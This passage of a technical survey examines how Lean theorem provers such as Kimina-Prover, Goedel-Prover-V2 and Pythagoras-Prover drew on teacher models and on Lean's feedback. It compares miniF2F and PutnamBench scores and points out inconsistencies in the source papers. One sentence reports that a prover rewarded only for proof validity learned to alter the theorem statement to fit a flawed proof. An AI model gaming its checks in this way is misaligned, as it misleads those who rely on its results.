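| 32 | 56.2% | 63.1% | 68.85% | 6.9 | 5.75 |
| 1,024 | 61.9% | 70.8% | 77.87% | 8.9 | 7.07 |

The 72B model reached 80.74% with 8,192 attempts. *Kimina-Prover Preview* states in its text that the 72B model led the 7B student by 7.87 points at 1,024 attempts, but its table gives a lead of 7.07. The larger figure would be right only if the student had scored exactly 70%.

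With a single attempt per problem, the 7B student scores about the same as a teacher ten times its size. The teacher does better only with more attempts, on problems it solves occasionally and the student almost never solves. DeepSeek's two models show the same pattern, but less strongly.

The developers present these results as the first clear evidence that neural provers improve with size. But the models differ in more than size, because the 72B model went through reinforcement learning and the students only imitated it. The students may also have started from a different base model. David Renshaw noticed that the released 7B model's internal name began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the team built it on a model already specialized in mathematics. If so, some of the ability that brings the 7B model close to its teacher came from that base model, not from Claude or the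 teacher.

One of the released student models solved nine of PutnamBench's more than 640 problems, with 64 attempts at each. Another 128 attempts raised the total only to ten, and Ünsal wrote that the team was still far from solving the hard problems.

### Proving or translating?

Auguste Poiroux, who works on autoformalization, questioned what the miniF2F scores measure, because most of the problems have informal solutions online. A model that had memorized those solutions would only need to translate them into Lean, so the benchmark would measure translation more than proving. Poiroux still found such translation impressive, but doubted that the model would do well on new Olympiad problems.

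The cold start fits this suspicion, since each of Claude's traces translated an existing informal proof into Lean. Liu replied that the team had tried to keep the test problems out of the training data. It removed problems that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a test problem, and separately removed test problems by competition and year. He also said the 72B model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, not the mathematical one. These measures make it unlikely that the prover's own training included the test problems. But they can't remove solutions that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on, and the point about the base model may not apply to the 7B student. Li gave more relevant evidence: the prover had found very long proofs for problems outside miniF2F that the team had formalized only as statements. But those problems may also have had informal solutions online.

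The team also fixed five faulty statements in the test set. These five problems account for about two percentage points of the score, so small differences between Kimina-Prover and provers tested on the old statements mean little.

### The July 2025 release

In July, Numina and Kimi released the weights of a new 72B model and two students. Their *Kimina-Prover-72B* reports that the model solved 84.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, up from 68.85% for the April model. AI-MO's *Kimina Prover* (2025), Numina's collection page on Hugging Face, lists the two students, at 8B and 1.7B parameters, and a 0.6B student that followed in August.

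*Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025) gives Numina's training recipe for the smallest students. The 1.7B student starts from Alibaba's newer Qwen3-1.7B, learns first from data that the 72B prover generated, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Each training step uses 256 samples, with eight attempts at each. In half of the samples, the model is given one of its own failed proofs with Lean's error message and has to correct it, a task that the April training did not include. A malformed answer gets no reward even if the proof is valid. By then, the full-size system had stricter rules that also rejected repetitive reasoning, penalized needless length and limited the share of comments.

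The table combines Numina's figures with the 8B score in *AI-MO/Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B* (2025), a hosting company's summary of that model. All the scores are for 32 attempts, without error correction:

| Model | After distillation | After its own reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.85% | 71.30% |
| 1.7B | 72.95% | 76.23% |
| 8B | 77.86% | – |
| 72B | – | 84.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped the 1.7B model solve eight more of the 244 problems, raising its score to 76.23%. Giving it one chance to correct each failed proof added another four, for 77.87%. The 76.23% figure comes from Numina's table. Numina's text gives 76.63%, a difference of one problem.

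The surprising result is in the first row, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 168 of the 244 problems after distillation alone, exactly as many as the 72B preview had solved in April with the same number of attempts. The small model had a much stronger teacher than the April students, and probably a better base model. If the July 72B model was developed from the April cold start, as their shared format suggests, then through it a model small enough to run on a phone learned the style of the traces Claude wrote for 20,000 problems.

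Numina also used Google's Gemini, another general model, to diversify its training problems by generating variants of existing ones.

The announcement of the July release, *Kimina-Prover* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025), focused mainly on test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps training while it works on the problem it has to solve. Ünsal had explained the method's appeal on the forum in April. Google DeepMind appeared to have used a general model to write variants of a hard problem for its own prover, AlphaProof, to practise on, and the Kimina team was considering something similar with intermediate lemmas, special cases and weaker versions of the theorem. The method takes far more computing than 32 attempts, so its results should be reported separately from the scores above. If a general model has to write the variants, the prover needs that model for every hard problem,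 not only during training.

Users reported that the small 1.7B and 8B students sometimes fell into loops on prompts as simple as proving that 2n + 1 is odd, though the wrong prompt format may have been part of the cause. The models learned Lean 4.15, and Bailey wrote in December 2025 that there were no plans to support later versions. A month later, Liu (2026) announced Numina's next system in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*. It runs on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 and uses no specially trained prover.

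## What did Goedel-Prover-V2 take from other models?

Goedel-Prover-V2 came out in summer 2025 in 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. DeepSeek and the Kimina team had each used a large prover of their own to train their small ones. The Goedel team had no large prover, so it fine-tuned two of Alibaba's open general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on proofs from DeepSeek's large prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It also used problems translated by Claude Sonnet 4 and new problems written by Qwen3-32B.

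Both Goedel-Prover-V2 models scored higher than the 671B prover that helped train them. Lin and colleagues concluded that formal theorem proving can advance "without access to extremely large models", vast computing resources or proprietary technology. Whether that is right depends on what each outside model contributed.

### Claude's translations

The team had trouble with the training problems for its earlier prover, *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 230,000 problems into Lean, which accepted 170,000 of the translations as well-formed statements. The team trained its own translation model, or formalizer, on these. To vary the style, it trained a second formalizer on translations from a public collection. The two formalizers produced 1.64 million statements, and the provers had solved more than 800,000 of them after eight rounds of expert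 iteration.

Many of the rest were probably mistranslated rather than hard. Lin and colleagues report that when people checked a sample of unsolved problems from such datasets, over 80% were misformalized, meaning that the formal statement did not match the original problem. If that sample was typical of this collection, about 650,000 of its statements were misformalized. Qwen2.5-72B had checked the translations for faithfulness before the team used them.

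For the new formalizer, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4 for 50,000 translations, each with its reasoning. The team used these examples to start an expert-iteration loop, in which they kept only translations that passed both Lean's check and a language model's judgment.

The judge's instructions include four worked examples. One rejects a Lean translation of an inequality about four positive numbers whose product is 1, because the translation leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive. Another, less reassuringly, approves a translation partly because "the logical flow of the proof" matches the original reasoning, although the Lean code contains a statement and no proof.

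Lin and colleagues compared the finished model, Goedel-Formalizer-V2, with the Kimina team's formalizer on 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. The new model translated 228 correctly and Kimina's 161. Lin and colleagues credit the difference to reasoning, since earlier formalizers wrote the Lean statement straight away. But size may explain some of it. According to Goedel-LM's *Goedel Formalizer V2 32B*, the page that accompanies the download, the test compared a 32B model with an 8B one. (The same page gives the winning score as 228 in its text and 226 in its table.)

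Neither source identifies who judged the 300 translations. If the judge was a language model like the one that selected the training data, the new formalizer had an advantage, because it had trained on translations that a similar model selected. Even if the judgments were correct, the new formalizer mistranslated about one problem in four.

Claude therefore influenced the provers indirectly, by providing training data for the model that wrote many of their problems. The provers did not train on Claude's reasoning, and Claude wrote none of their proofs.

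### Problems from failed proofs

Human-written problem collections contain a limited number of problems that a prover can solve only some of the time. Goedel-Prover-V2 creates more of these problems in two ways, which it calls scaffolded data synthesis.

One of Goedel-Prover-V2's ways of getting subgoals needs no outside model. When the prover fails to prove a hard theorem, its attempt may still contain useful subgoals. A Lean tactic called `extract_goal` writes out the goal where the proof is stuck as a separate theorem, with all the hypotheses available at that point. DeepSeek had instead obtained its subgoals from V3's plans.

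Suppose the theorem is that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The prover might decide to show first that the remainder is 1 on division by 16, and get stuck. The extracted problem would be:

```lean
theorem subgoal (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n ^ 2 % 16 = 1 := by sorry
```

This is false, since 3² is 9. A failed attempt is a likely place to find false subgoals, so the team also adds the negation of each extracted statement:

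```lean
theorem subgoal_neg :
    ¬ ∀ (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 1), n ^ 2 % 16 = 1 := by sorry
```

The prover can prove the negation with a single counterexample, n = 3. Nobody has to know in advance which of the two statements is true, because Lean will accept a proof of only one. The prover also gets practice recognizing false statements, which the first Kimina-Prover lacked.

Negation does not help when a statement is true but differs in meaning from the original problem. This matters little for extracted subgoals, which have no original to match, but more for problems first written in ordinary language.

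### Easier and harder problems from Qwen

The other way starts with Qwen3-32B solving a problem in words rather than in Lean, for the same reason that DeepSeek asked V3 only for outlines. If the prover had failed on the problem, Qwen then proposes simpler ones, each based on a core step of the solution. If the prover had succeeded, Qwen writes at least ten harder variants in a single response, because separate requests tended to produce the same problem again.

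The instructions suggest several ways to make a problem harder, such as changing the numbers, adding terms to an inequality or replacing real numbers with complex ones. One suggestion is to disguise the condition a + b + c = 1 by substitution. Here is how that could work. If a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, then ab + bc + ca ≤ 1/3. Now write a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z. The condition becomes 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1, and multiplying by xyz turns it into

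xy + yz + zx = xyz

The left side of the inequality becomes (x + y + z)/xyz, so the new problem is to prove that 3(x + y + z) ≤ xyz. The mathematics is the same, but a prover that has only learned to recognize the original form will make little progress.

The formalizer translates each new problem twice. Qwen3-8B compares each translation with the original wording three times, and the majority result stands. The team keeps at most one translation per problem. In the example, a translation that omitted the requirement that x, y and z be positive would be false, because x = 1, y = 1 and z = −1 satisfy the condition but not the inequality.

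Qwen3-32B then judges four times whether each Lean statement is true and whether it is too easy. The team discards a problem as too easy only if Qwen3-32B judges it too easy all four times. If Qwen3-32B judges a statement false most of the time, the team adds its negation instead. Lin and colleagues accept losing some good problems to this filter so that the prover doesn't waste time on bad ones.

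In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Lin and colleagues say the prover generates questions "for its own training". That description is fair for `extract_goal` but less fair for the variants, because Qwen3-32B wrote them and a formalizer that had learned from Claude translated them.

### From DeepSeek's proofs to a finished prover

The 8B and 32B models went through the same stages. First, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 671B attempted a large number of problems, and the team fine-tuned both Qwen3 models on the resulting proofs and reasoning traces. This was the most direct borrowing from outside, because the provers learned to imitate another prover's complete output, including a way of reasoning that came from DeepSeek-V3's plans.

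The next stage taught the models to correct their own mistakes. For example, a proof that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2 might fail because it calls the tactic `linarith` without first stating that (a − b)² can't be negative. Lean's error message shows where `linarith` failed and which facts it had available, so a model can use the message to add the missing fact and keep the rest of the proof. The team got examples of such corrections from its own newly trained models and DeepSeek's 671B prover. The 671B model's share of this work ran on 144 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, but Lin and colleagues don't say for how long, so the total amount of computing is unknown.

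Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on the proofs and corrections together, then used the resulting models to produce the scaffolded data. They fine-tuned on that data too and finished with reinforcement learning. They mention no further data from DeepSeek's provers after the correction stage.

Half of the reinforcement learning inputs were requests for a whole proof. The other half were requests to correct a failed proof, given with its error message. The model made eight attempts at each input, so the team's limits on the success rate (above 0 and up to 0.75) allowed one to six successes.

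The reward calculation also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is then 0.875, but if six succeed, each has an advantage of only 0.25. The developers tried several versions of GRPO and saw no significant difference between them, so the choice of problems probably mattered more than the formula.

The 8B model received about 46,000 different inputs. For the 32B model, the paper gives 67,000 in one place and 64,000 in another. Either figure means more than half a million attempts, all checked by Lean.

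The developers also considered letting the model call Lean as a tool while it was writing. They decided against it partly because they thought it would be especially hard for models this small to follow a tool-calling protocol in the middle of long and complex Lean code.

### Averaging models

Late in training, the developers noticed that the models were getting more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32. The models' attempts had become too similar, and if all 32 follow the same wrong idea, they all fail.

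The remedy was to average the trained model with the model from which that training had started, parameter by parameter:

new parameters = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters before training, θ for those after it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.8, a parameter that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.58. The average keeps most of what the model has learned and recovers some of the variety it has lost. The team averaged after the correction stage, after training on the scaffolded data, and after reinforcement learning.

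To measure the effects, Lin and colleagues took copies of the model after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged each using four values of α, from 0.6 to 0.9. More reinforcement learning steadily improved pass@1. Pass@32 levelled off without self-correction but kept rising with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the earlier fine-tuning had included too few good examples of corrections, so the model had more left to learn. If so, Lean's feedback helped most with self-correction, for which the teacher models had supplied few good examples.

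Giving more weight to the earlier model lowered pass@1, while pass@32 was best at an intermediate value of α. The improvement was larger with self-correction. (At one point the paper calls α the weight of the earlier model, which is the opposite of its formula. Its description of the results agrees with the formula.)

These experiments show what reinforcement learning and averaging added. Lin and colleagues report no experiment that leaves out Claude's translations, Qwen's variants or DeepSeek's proofs, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

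### The scores

These are the results on the miniF2F test problems. Self-correction means up to two revisions of each failed proof.

| Attempts per problem | 8B | 8B with self-correction | 32B | 32B with self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 1,024 | 87.9% | 89.3% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 8,192 | 90.2% | – | 92.2% | – |

The paper's text attaches the 92.6% to 8,192 attempts, but its detailed results for self-correction stop at 1,024.

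The 8B model leads DeepSeek's 671B prover by only about five problems with 32 attempts and three with 8,192. The team's first announcement claimed only a tie, with the 8B model at 83.0% on its download page, Goedel-LM's *Goedel Prover V2 8B*. Still, the 8B model had matched one of its teacher models with about an eightieth of the parameters.

Self-correction adds about two points with 32 attempts, but with two revisions each, those attempts can include up to 96 proofs. The 32B model nearly matches the self-corrected score, reaching 90.5%, with 128 separate attempts and no corrections. The advantage of self-correction is that it uses less text. An attempt with its two revisions can use up to 40,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for an attempt without them, so the total token limit for 128 uncorrected attempts is three times the limit for 32 corrected ones.

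The developers also tried up to five revisions with a longer text limit. With 32 attempts, the average score rose to 92.7%, slightly more than the 32B model achieves with 8,192 uncorrected attempts. When they removed Lean's error messages and told the model only to try again, the results were significantly worse. Removing the model's earlier reasoning hurt the results less. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the information in the error messages, not just from the extra chances to revise.

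On PutnamBench, the 32B model has a much clearer lead over DeepSeek's 671B model. With 32 attempts per problem, the 32B model solved 43 or 44 problems (the paper gives both figures), and DeepSeek's solved 22. The correct figure is probably 43, because the paper says that self-correction added 14 problems and brought the total to 57. With self-correction and 184 attempts per problem (192 according to the download page), the 32B model solved 86 problems. DeepSeek's model had solved 47 with 1,024 attempts.

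The team also built a harder benchmark, MathOlympiadBench, with 360 human-checked problems. While doing so, it found at least three Olympiad problems in miniF2F whose Lean versions differed from the originals. One problem from 1981 is to find f(4, 1981) for a given function f. The miniF2F version requires only a proof of the rule that gives each value of f(4, y) from the previous one, which is a step toward the answer.

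### Three related families

The table shows where each family's starting material came from. For Kimina, it covers the first release, described in *Kimina-Prover Preview*, not the July 2025 models.

| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover Preview | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B); DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base (7B) | Qwen2.5-72B (72B); probably Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | Qwen3-8B; Qwen3-32B |
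| Problems | Public collections, autoformalization, DeepSeek-V3's subgoals | Mostly NuminaMath, through the team's own formalizer | A formalizer that began with Claude Sonnet 4's translations; variants from Qwen3-32B; subgoals from failed proofs |
| Reasoning to imitate | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
| Proofs to imitate | A 7B DeepSeek prover | Human annotators | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B and 671B) |
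| Teacher of the small provers | The 671B prover | The 72B prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |

The families are more closely related than the columns show. According to Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek took extra training problems from public collections that included the first Goedel-Prover's data. Many of those problems came from the formalizer trained on data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was probably trained on statements written in Claude's style, and its proofs were then used to train Goedel-Prover-V2. If so, a Claude model influenced all three families.

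### Did it work without extremely large models?

Taken literally, Lin and colleagues' conclusion is wrong. In their introduction, they complain that earlier successes typically depended on massive models such as the 671B DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but they used that same model to write proofs and corrections for their own training. They also used Claude Sonnet 4, which is proprietary.

The evidence does support a weaker claim, that the Goedel team did not have to train an extremely large model and only had to use the outputs of models that other companies had trained. DeepSeek had published its prover's weights, so anyone with enough processors could do the same. Once trained, the provers run without the larger models. A user may still want a larger model for hard theorems. *Gödel's Poetry*, for example, uses Goedel-Prover-V2 by default, but when a direct proof fails, it uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write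 a proof sketch.

Qwen3-32B's role is better evidence for the original conclusion. The larger student started from this model, so the teacher was no larger than the student. The team used Qwen3-32B to generate the variants and judge whether they were true and hard enough, and used the even smaller Qwen3-8B to check the translations. For these jobs, at least, the team did not need a teacher larger than its larger student.

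That leaves Claude's translations and DeepSeek's proofs. A small prover can evidently supply the first proofs for training. The first Goedel-Prover started with proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7B model that solved 50.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, and itself reached 57.6%. But the first Goedel-Prover was far weaker than Goedel-Prover-V2, and it too had learned from problems that depended partly on Claude.

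Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the proofs used to train Goedel-Prover-V2 came from each DeepSeek prover. The simplest test would be to repeat the training with proofs from DeepSeek's 7B prover alone, but this would not entirely remove the 671B prover's influence, because the 7B prover had learned from it. A cleaner test would start from Qwen3-32B's own attempts, keep the proofs that Lean accepts, and use Qwen in place of Claude to train the formalizer.

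## How much skill was inherited, and how much came from Lean's feedback?

Goedel-Prover-V2 outscored the 671B prover whose proofs it had trained on, whereas a student that only imitated its teacher could at best match it. Lean makes it possible to surpass the teacher by checking the teacher's proofs, so that the student trains only on the correct ones.

### How a student overtakes its teacher

The first Goedel-Prover is the clearest case, since student and teacher were trained from the same 7B base model. Lin and colleagues had the teacher, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, attempt each statement 16 times. They kept one Lean-accepted proof for each statement that had any, and trained the base model on these proofs. Each new prover then wrote proofs for the next round. After eight rounds, the prover solved 57.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each, while the teacher solved 54.9% with 3,200.

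Suppose a teacher has a 5% chance per attempt of proving each of 1,000 medium problems, and a 0.1% chance for each of 1,000 hard ones. If it tries every problem 16 times, about 816 of its 32,000 attempts succeed. These successes cover about 560 of the medium problems (1 − 0.95^16 = 56%) and 16 of the hard ones. A student trained on all 32,000 attempts would learn to fail as often as the teacher. Lean removes the failures, so the student trains only on correct proofs of about 576 problems.

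Suppose this training raises the student's chance of success per attempt to 20% on medium problems and 1% on hard ones. With 16 attempts per problem, the student solves about 972 medium and 149 hard problems, nearly twice the teacher's total. It can then train on those 1,121 proofs with no further help from the teacher.

The method stops working on problems the teacher is very unlikely to solve. If the teacher has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will almost never produce a proof for Lean to select.

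Finding rare proofs takes a lot of computation. For the Goedel team's full set of 1.78 million statements, each round took six hours on 64 H100 processors to write the proofs and ten hours on 8,000 CPUs to check them. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days on expert iteration for an earlier prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver. By Lin and colleagues' count, that prover and a related model had together proved 15,700 of the 140,000 problems in Lean Workbook, a public collection translated from a mathematics forum.

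Some of the student's lead over its DeepSeek teacher may come from having more or better statements to prove, as well as from filtering. The Goedel team found that its provers kept improving as the number of statements grew, and DeepSeek had trained the teacher on its own private dataset.

### Could the provers have copied their skill in Lean?

In April 2025, the Kimina developers gave their 72B prover and two leading general models 32 attempts at each miniF2F test problem. *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of Olympiad and AIME problems:

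| Model | All test problems | Olympiad (of 20) | AIME (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 24.59% | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.70% | 1 | 2 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | 68.85% | 4 | 7 |

(The developers call the OpenAI model o3 in part of their text but o3-mini in the table and elsewhere, so o3-mini is probably right.)

*Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that both general models could solve all 15 AIME problems in ordinary language but could not reliably write the solutions in Lean. Gemini often produced invalid proofs, and the OpenAI model tended to fall back on informal answers. Kimina-Prover therefore could not have got its final skill in Lean by copying models like these.

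However, the comparison leaves out Kimina-Prover's actual teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have been better at Lean than the other two. Even a score for Claude would be a poor measure of what it contributed, because it only had to explain finished proofs, which is easier than finding them. People had written those proofs, so Kimina-Prover could have copied some of its Lean skill from them.

An experiment with the first Goedel-Prover also suggests that provers could inherit little ready-made Lean skill from the general models of the time. Lin and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview to write Lean proofs, extracted an outline from each, and had DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 prove the subgoals. This solved 76 of the 244 miniF2F validation problems. DeepSeek's prover solved 158 alone, and the outlines added only one more. DeepSeek-V3's plans were much more useful a few months later, so the result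 may reflect this particular pipeline as much as the general model.

Kimina-Prover's progress during reinforcement learning is the best evidence of what Lean's feedback added. Its score with 32 attempts rose from about 61.8% to nearly 69%, a gain of about 17 problems, while its average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to more than 10,000. Progress came with sudden jumps and some reversals, especially between rounds 50 and 150. By round 150, the model had made 1.2 million attempts, 60 times the number of Claude's traces.

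Before most of Lean's feedback, the model could already solve about nine-tenths of the problems counted in its final score. That ability drew on Alibaba's original training, the human proofs, Claude and Kimi k1.5. The remaining tenth doesn't measure how much skill came from Lean, because pass@32 can hide a large gain in reliability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 50% per attempt, its pass@32 rises only from 97% to almost 100%.

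A teacher's examples can affect how much a student later learns from Lean, so the two contributions are not simply additive. The developers found that models whose cold start included Kimi k1.5's informal reasoning did significantly better during reinforcement learning than models trained on formal reasoning alone.

### Provers with fewer outside teachers

To separate the two sources of skill, developers would have to train two copies of the same base model on the same problems with the same computing budget. One copy would start with a teacher's proofs and traces, and the other with only its own attempts that Lean accepted. None of the three teams has published such a comparison. Several other projects approximate parts of it, but most of them also had teachers.

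Only one of the first Goedel-Prover's two formalizers had learned from Claude. For the last round of training, Lin and colleagues compared provers trained on statements from either formalizer alone or from both. The prover scored 56.5% on miniF2F without the Claude-derived statements, 56.2% with only those statements, and 57.6% with both. Claude's style of translation was therefore no better than the other, and most of its value seems to have come from adding variety. The test does not completely remove Claude's influence, because the prover that wrote the proofs for this round had already trained on both kinds of statement.

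*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained one model as both a conjecturer, which proposes new theorems, and a prover, which tries to prove them. For example, given that n(n + 1) is always even, the conjecturer might propose that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always divisible by 6. The conjecturer trains on its earlier proposals that the current prover could barely prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. The prover learns by ordinary expert iteration.

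The system generated 51.3 billion tokens during training in Lean and proved 28.5% of the Lean Workbook statements, compared with 13.1% for the previous best result from expert iteration. The finished model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 3,200 attempts per problem.

STP had no help from a stronger model during this training, but Dong and Ma started it from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a version of DeepSeek's prover from before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had fine-tuned that version on data derived from an earlier prover. Dong and Ma report in *STP model Lean*, the page that accompanies the download, that the starting model scored 53.3% with 3,200 attempts and that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised this to only 54.9%. The page lists 61.7% for STP, presumably for a version before the one in the published paper. Self-play therefore added between 8 and 12 points to the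 inherited prover. This is probably the best measurement of what a prover can gain from Lean without a new teacher, although STP may also have used far more computing than DeepSeek did.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's self-play produced conjectures that tended to cluster around particular topics, even when the starting statements were varied, and that the constantly changing training data made learning unstable.

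BFS-Prover, the stepwise prover whose 70.8% score on miniF2F appeared earlier, reached 72.95% in its best configuration. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and says BFS-Prover's developers did not release its training data or pipeline. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it was trained on undisclosed outputs from other models. A general model's contribution is easier to see in the later BFS-Prover-V2, whose 32B version solved 86.1% of the miniF2F problems by itself and 95.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, a difference of about 22 problems.

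**NanoProof**, Kripner and Straka's own prover, has the fewest outside teachers of the four systems. They trained a language model from scratch on ten billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib's human-written proofs. To prepare these steps, they built a tool that splits compact proofs into small moves and arranges them as a tree.

The tree matters because NanoProof can work on separate goals independently. A proof by induction, for example, splits into a base case and an inductive step. In the reinforcement learning phase, the reward for a complete proof is −d, where d is the depth of its tree. If the base case takes one tactic after the induction and the inductive step takes three, the depth is 4 and the reward is −4. The model learns to prefer short proofs, whereas the usual verifier reward is the same for every accepted proof.

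NanoProof practised on about 97,000 statements from a collection by the Kimina developers. It tried problems less often if it had proved them several times in a row or had never proved them. Kripner and Straka found that it solved 51.3% of the validation problems after 45 hours of this training. The final model solved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 searches per problem, each of up to 512 steps.

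No other model wrote proofs or reasoning traces for NanoProof. Its practice statements did come from a model, however, since they were automatic translations of informal problems. The result shows that human proofs and Lean's feedback are enough to solve about half of miniF2F, roughly what DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 achieved with 32 whole attempts. (The budgets are not equivalent, because NanoProof checks every step with Lean as it searches.)

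The gap between NanoProof's score and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's 88.1% does not measure the value of teachers. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining a base model like Qwen2.5 takes about a thousand times as much compute as their whole project. A larger version of NanoProof might close some of the gap without a teacher.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that learns without even human proofs. It starts with only axioms and rules of inference, then alternates between searching for proofs and saving useful theorems to use as lemmas. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems that people had written. Proof skill can therefore arise without a teacher, though this does not show that the method could produce a prover as strong as those in the three families.

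### Pythagoras-Prover and its teachers

Pythagoras-Prover, released in June 2026, might seem to separate inherited skill from skill gained through Lean's feedback, because each model trains on its own proofs in the last stage. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present it as evidence that strong provers "need not rely exclusively on frontier-scale models". The 4B version solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek's 671B prover, and the 32B version solved 89.8%.

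But outside models contributed at nearly every earlier stage. Goedel-Prover-V2's formalizer translated the problems into Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B wrote the first proofs. It made two attempts at each of 852,641 statements, and Lean accepted a proof for 28.1% of them. Leang and colleagues sorted the errors in the failed proofs into seven types, such as failed tactics and confusion between integers and natural numbers. They then gave the failed proofs and Lean's messages to Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, and asked for simpler problems about the step that had gone wrong. Lean accepted proofs for 79.2% of these new problems. The new problems depended on both Lean's feedback to locate the difficulty and the Qwen models' knowledge to turn it into an exercise.

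With harder competition problems added, this produced about 800,000 checked examples. Leang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on them, from easy to hard, and then used reinforcement learning. They say reinforcement learning brought only modest gains because the earlier training was good enough to leave little room for improvement.

In the final stage, another Qwen model rewrote each training statement in five ways, for example by simplifying it, generalizing it or turning one proof step into a separate problem. Each Pythagoras model then wrote one proof for every new statement and trained on the results. Lean did not check most of these proofs, because running it on about two million examples would have taken too much computation. A simpler test confirmed only that each proof referred to the right statement. When Leang and colleagues later checked a random 2,000 with Lean,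 87.8% passed, so roughly one training proof in eight was faulty.

| Model | After fine-tuning on checked examples | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 79.10% | 86.07% |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 84.02% | 89.75% |

The smaller model solved 17 more problems and the larger one 14 more. Leang and colleagues credit the self-written proofs, but the finished models had also been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the last stage. It does suggest that a prover can improve by training on its own outputs without Lean checking each one, provided most are correct. Some checking is still important. When the team checked only whether a proof was valid, the model learned to change the statement to fit a flawed proof.

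The 32B version also outperformed Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the prover that had written its first proofs. When Leang and colleagues ran both, their model solved eight test problems that the older prover missed, and missed only one that the older prover solved. The two have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the lead.

Skill that a student has only memorized should disappear when the problems change. Leang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite the miniF2F test problems and kept two variants of each. Every prover they tested did worse, with Pythagoras-Prover-32B falling to 85.0% and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B to 83.6%, but the drops are small enough to rule out pure memorization of the original statements. Pythagoras-Prover-4B lost only 2.9 points, compared with 4.5 for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, but training on the same kinds of rewriting gave it an advantage.

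Most of the models that helped to train Pythagoras-Prover had no more than about 30 billion parameters. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had itself learned from DeepSeek's 671B prover, and its formalizer had learned from Claude. Pythagoras-Prover shows how much a small team can do by building on earlier distillation, but not that the large models were unnecessary.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or reliability?

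In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. In their tests, trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with or overtook them when both had many attempts. If this is right, which problems a prover can solve depends mainly on its base model and teachers, and Lean's feedback only helps it solve them more often.

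Critics replied that longer training on suitable problems can extend what a model is able to solve. They also objected to counting correct final answers, because a base model with enough attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Formal proving avoids this because Lean checks every step.

Lin and colleagues report miniF2F scores for two provers before and after such training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a related method, trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

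| Prover | 32 attempts | 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First Goedel-Prover, supervised training only | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| The same, after GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| The same, after DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised training only | 48.2% | 53.3% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 54.9% |

The Goedel results with GRPO support Yue and colleagues, because the gain falls from about seven problems with 32 attempts to one with 3,200. The DeepSeek results fit their argument less well, because the gain hardly shrinks with more attempts and is even larger with 25,600, at 2.7 points (58.5% against 55.8%). Neither result is decisive, because the differences are only a few problems and repeated runs of the same prover vary by half a point or more.

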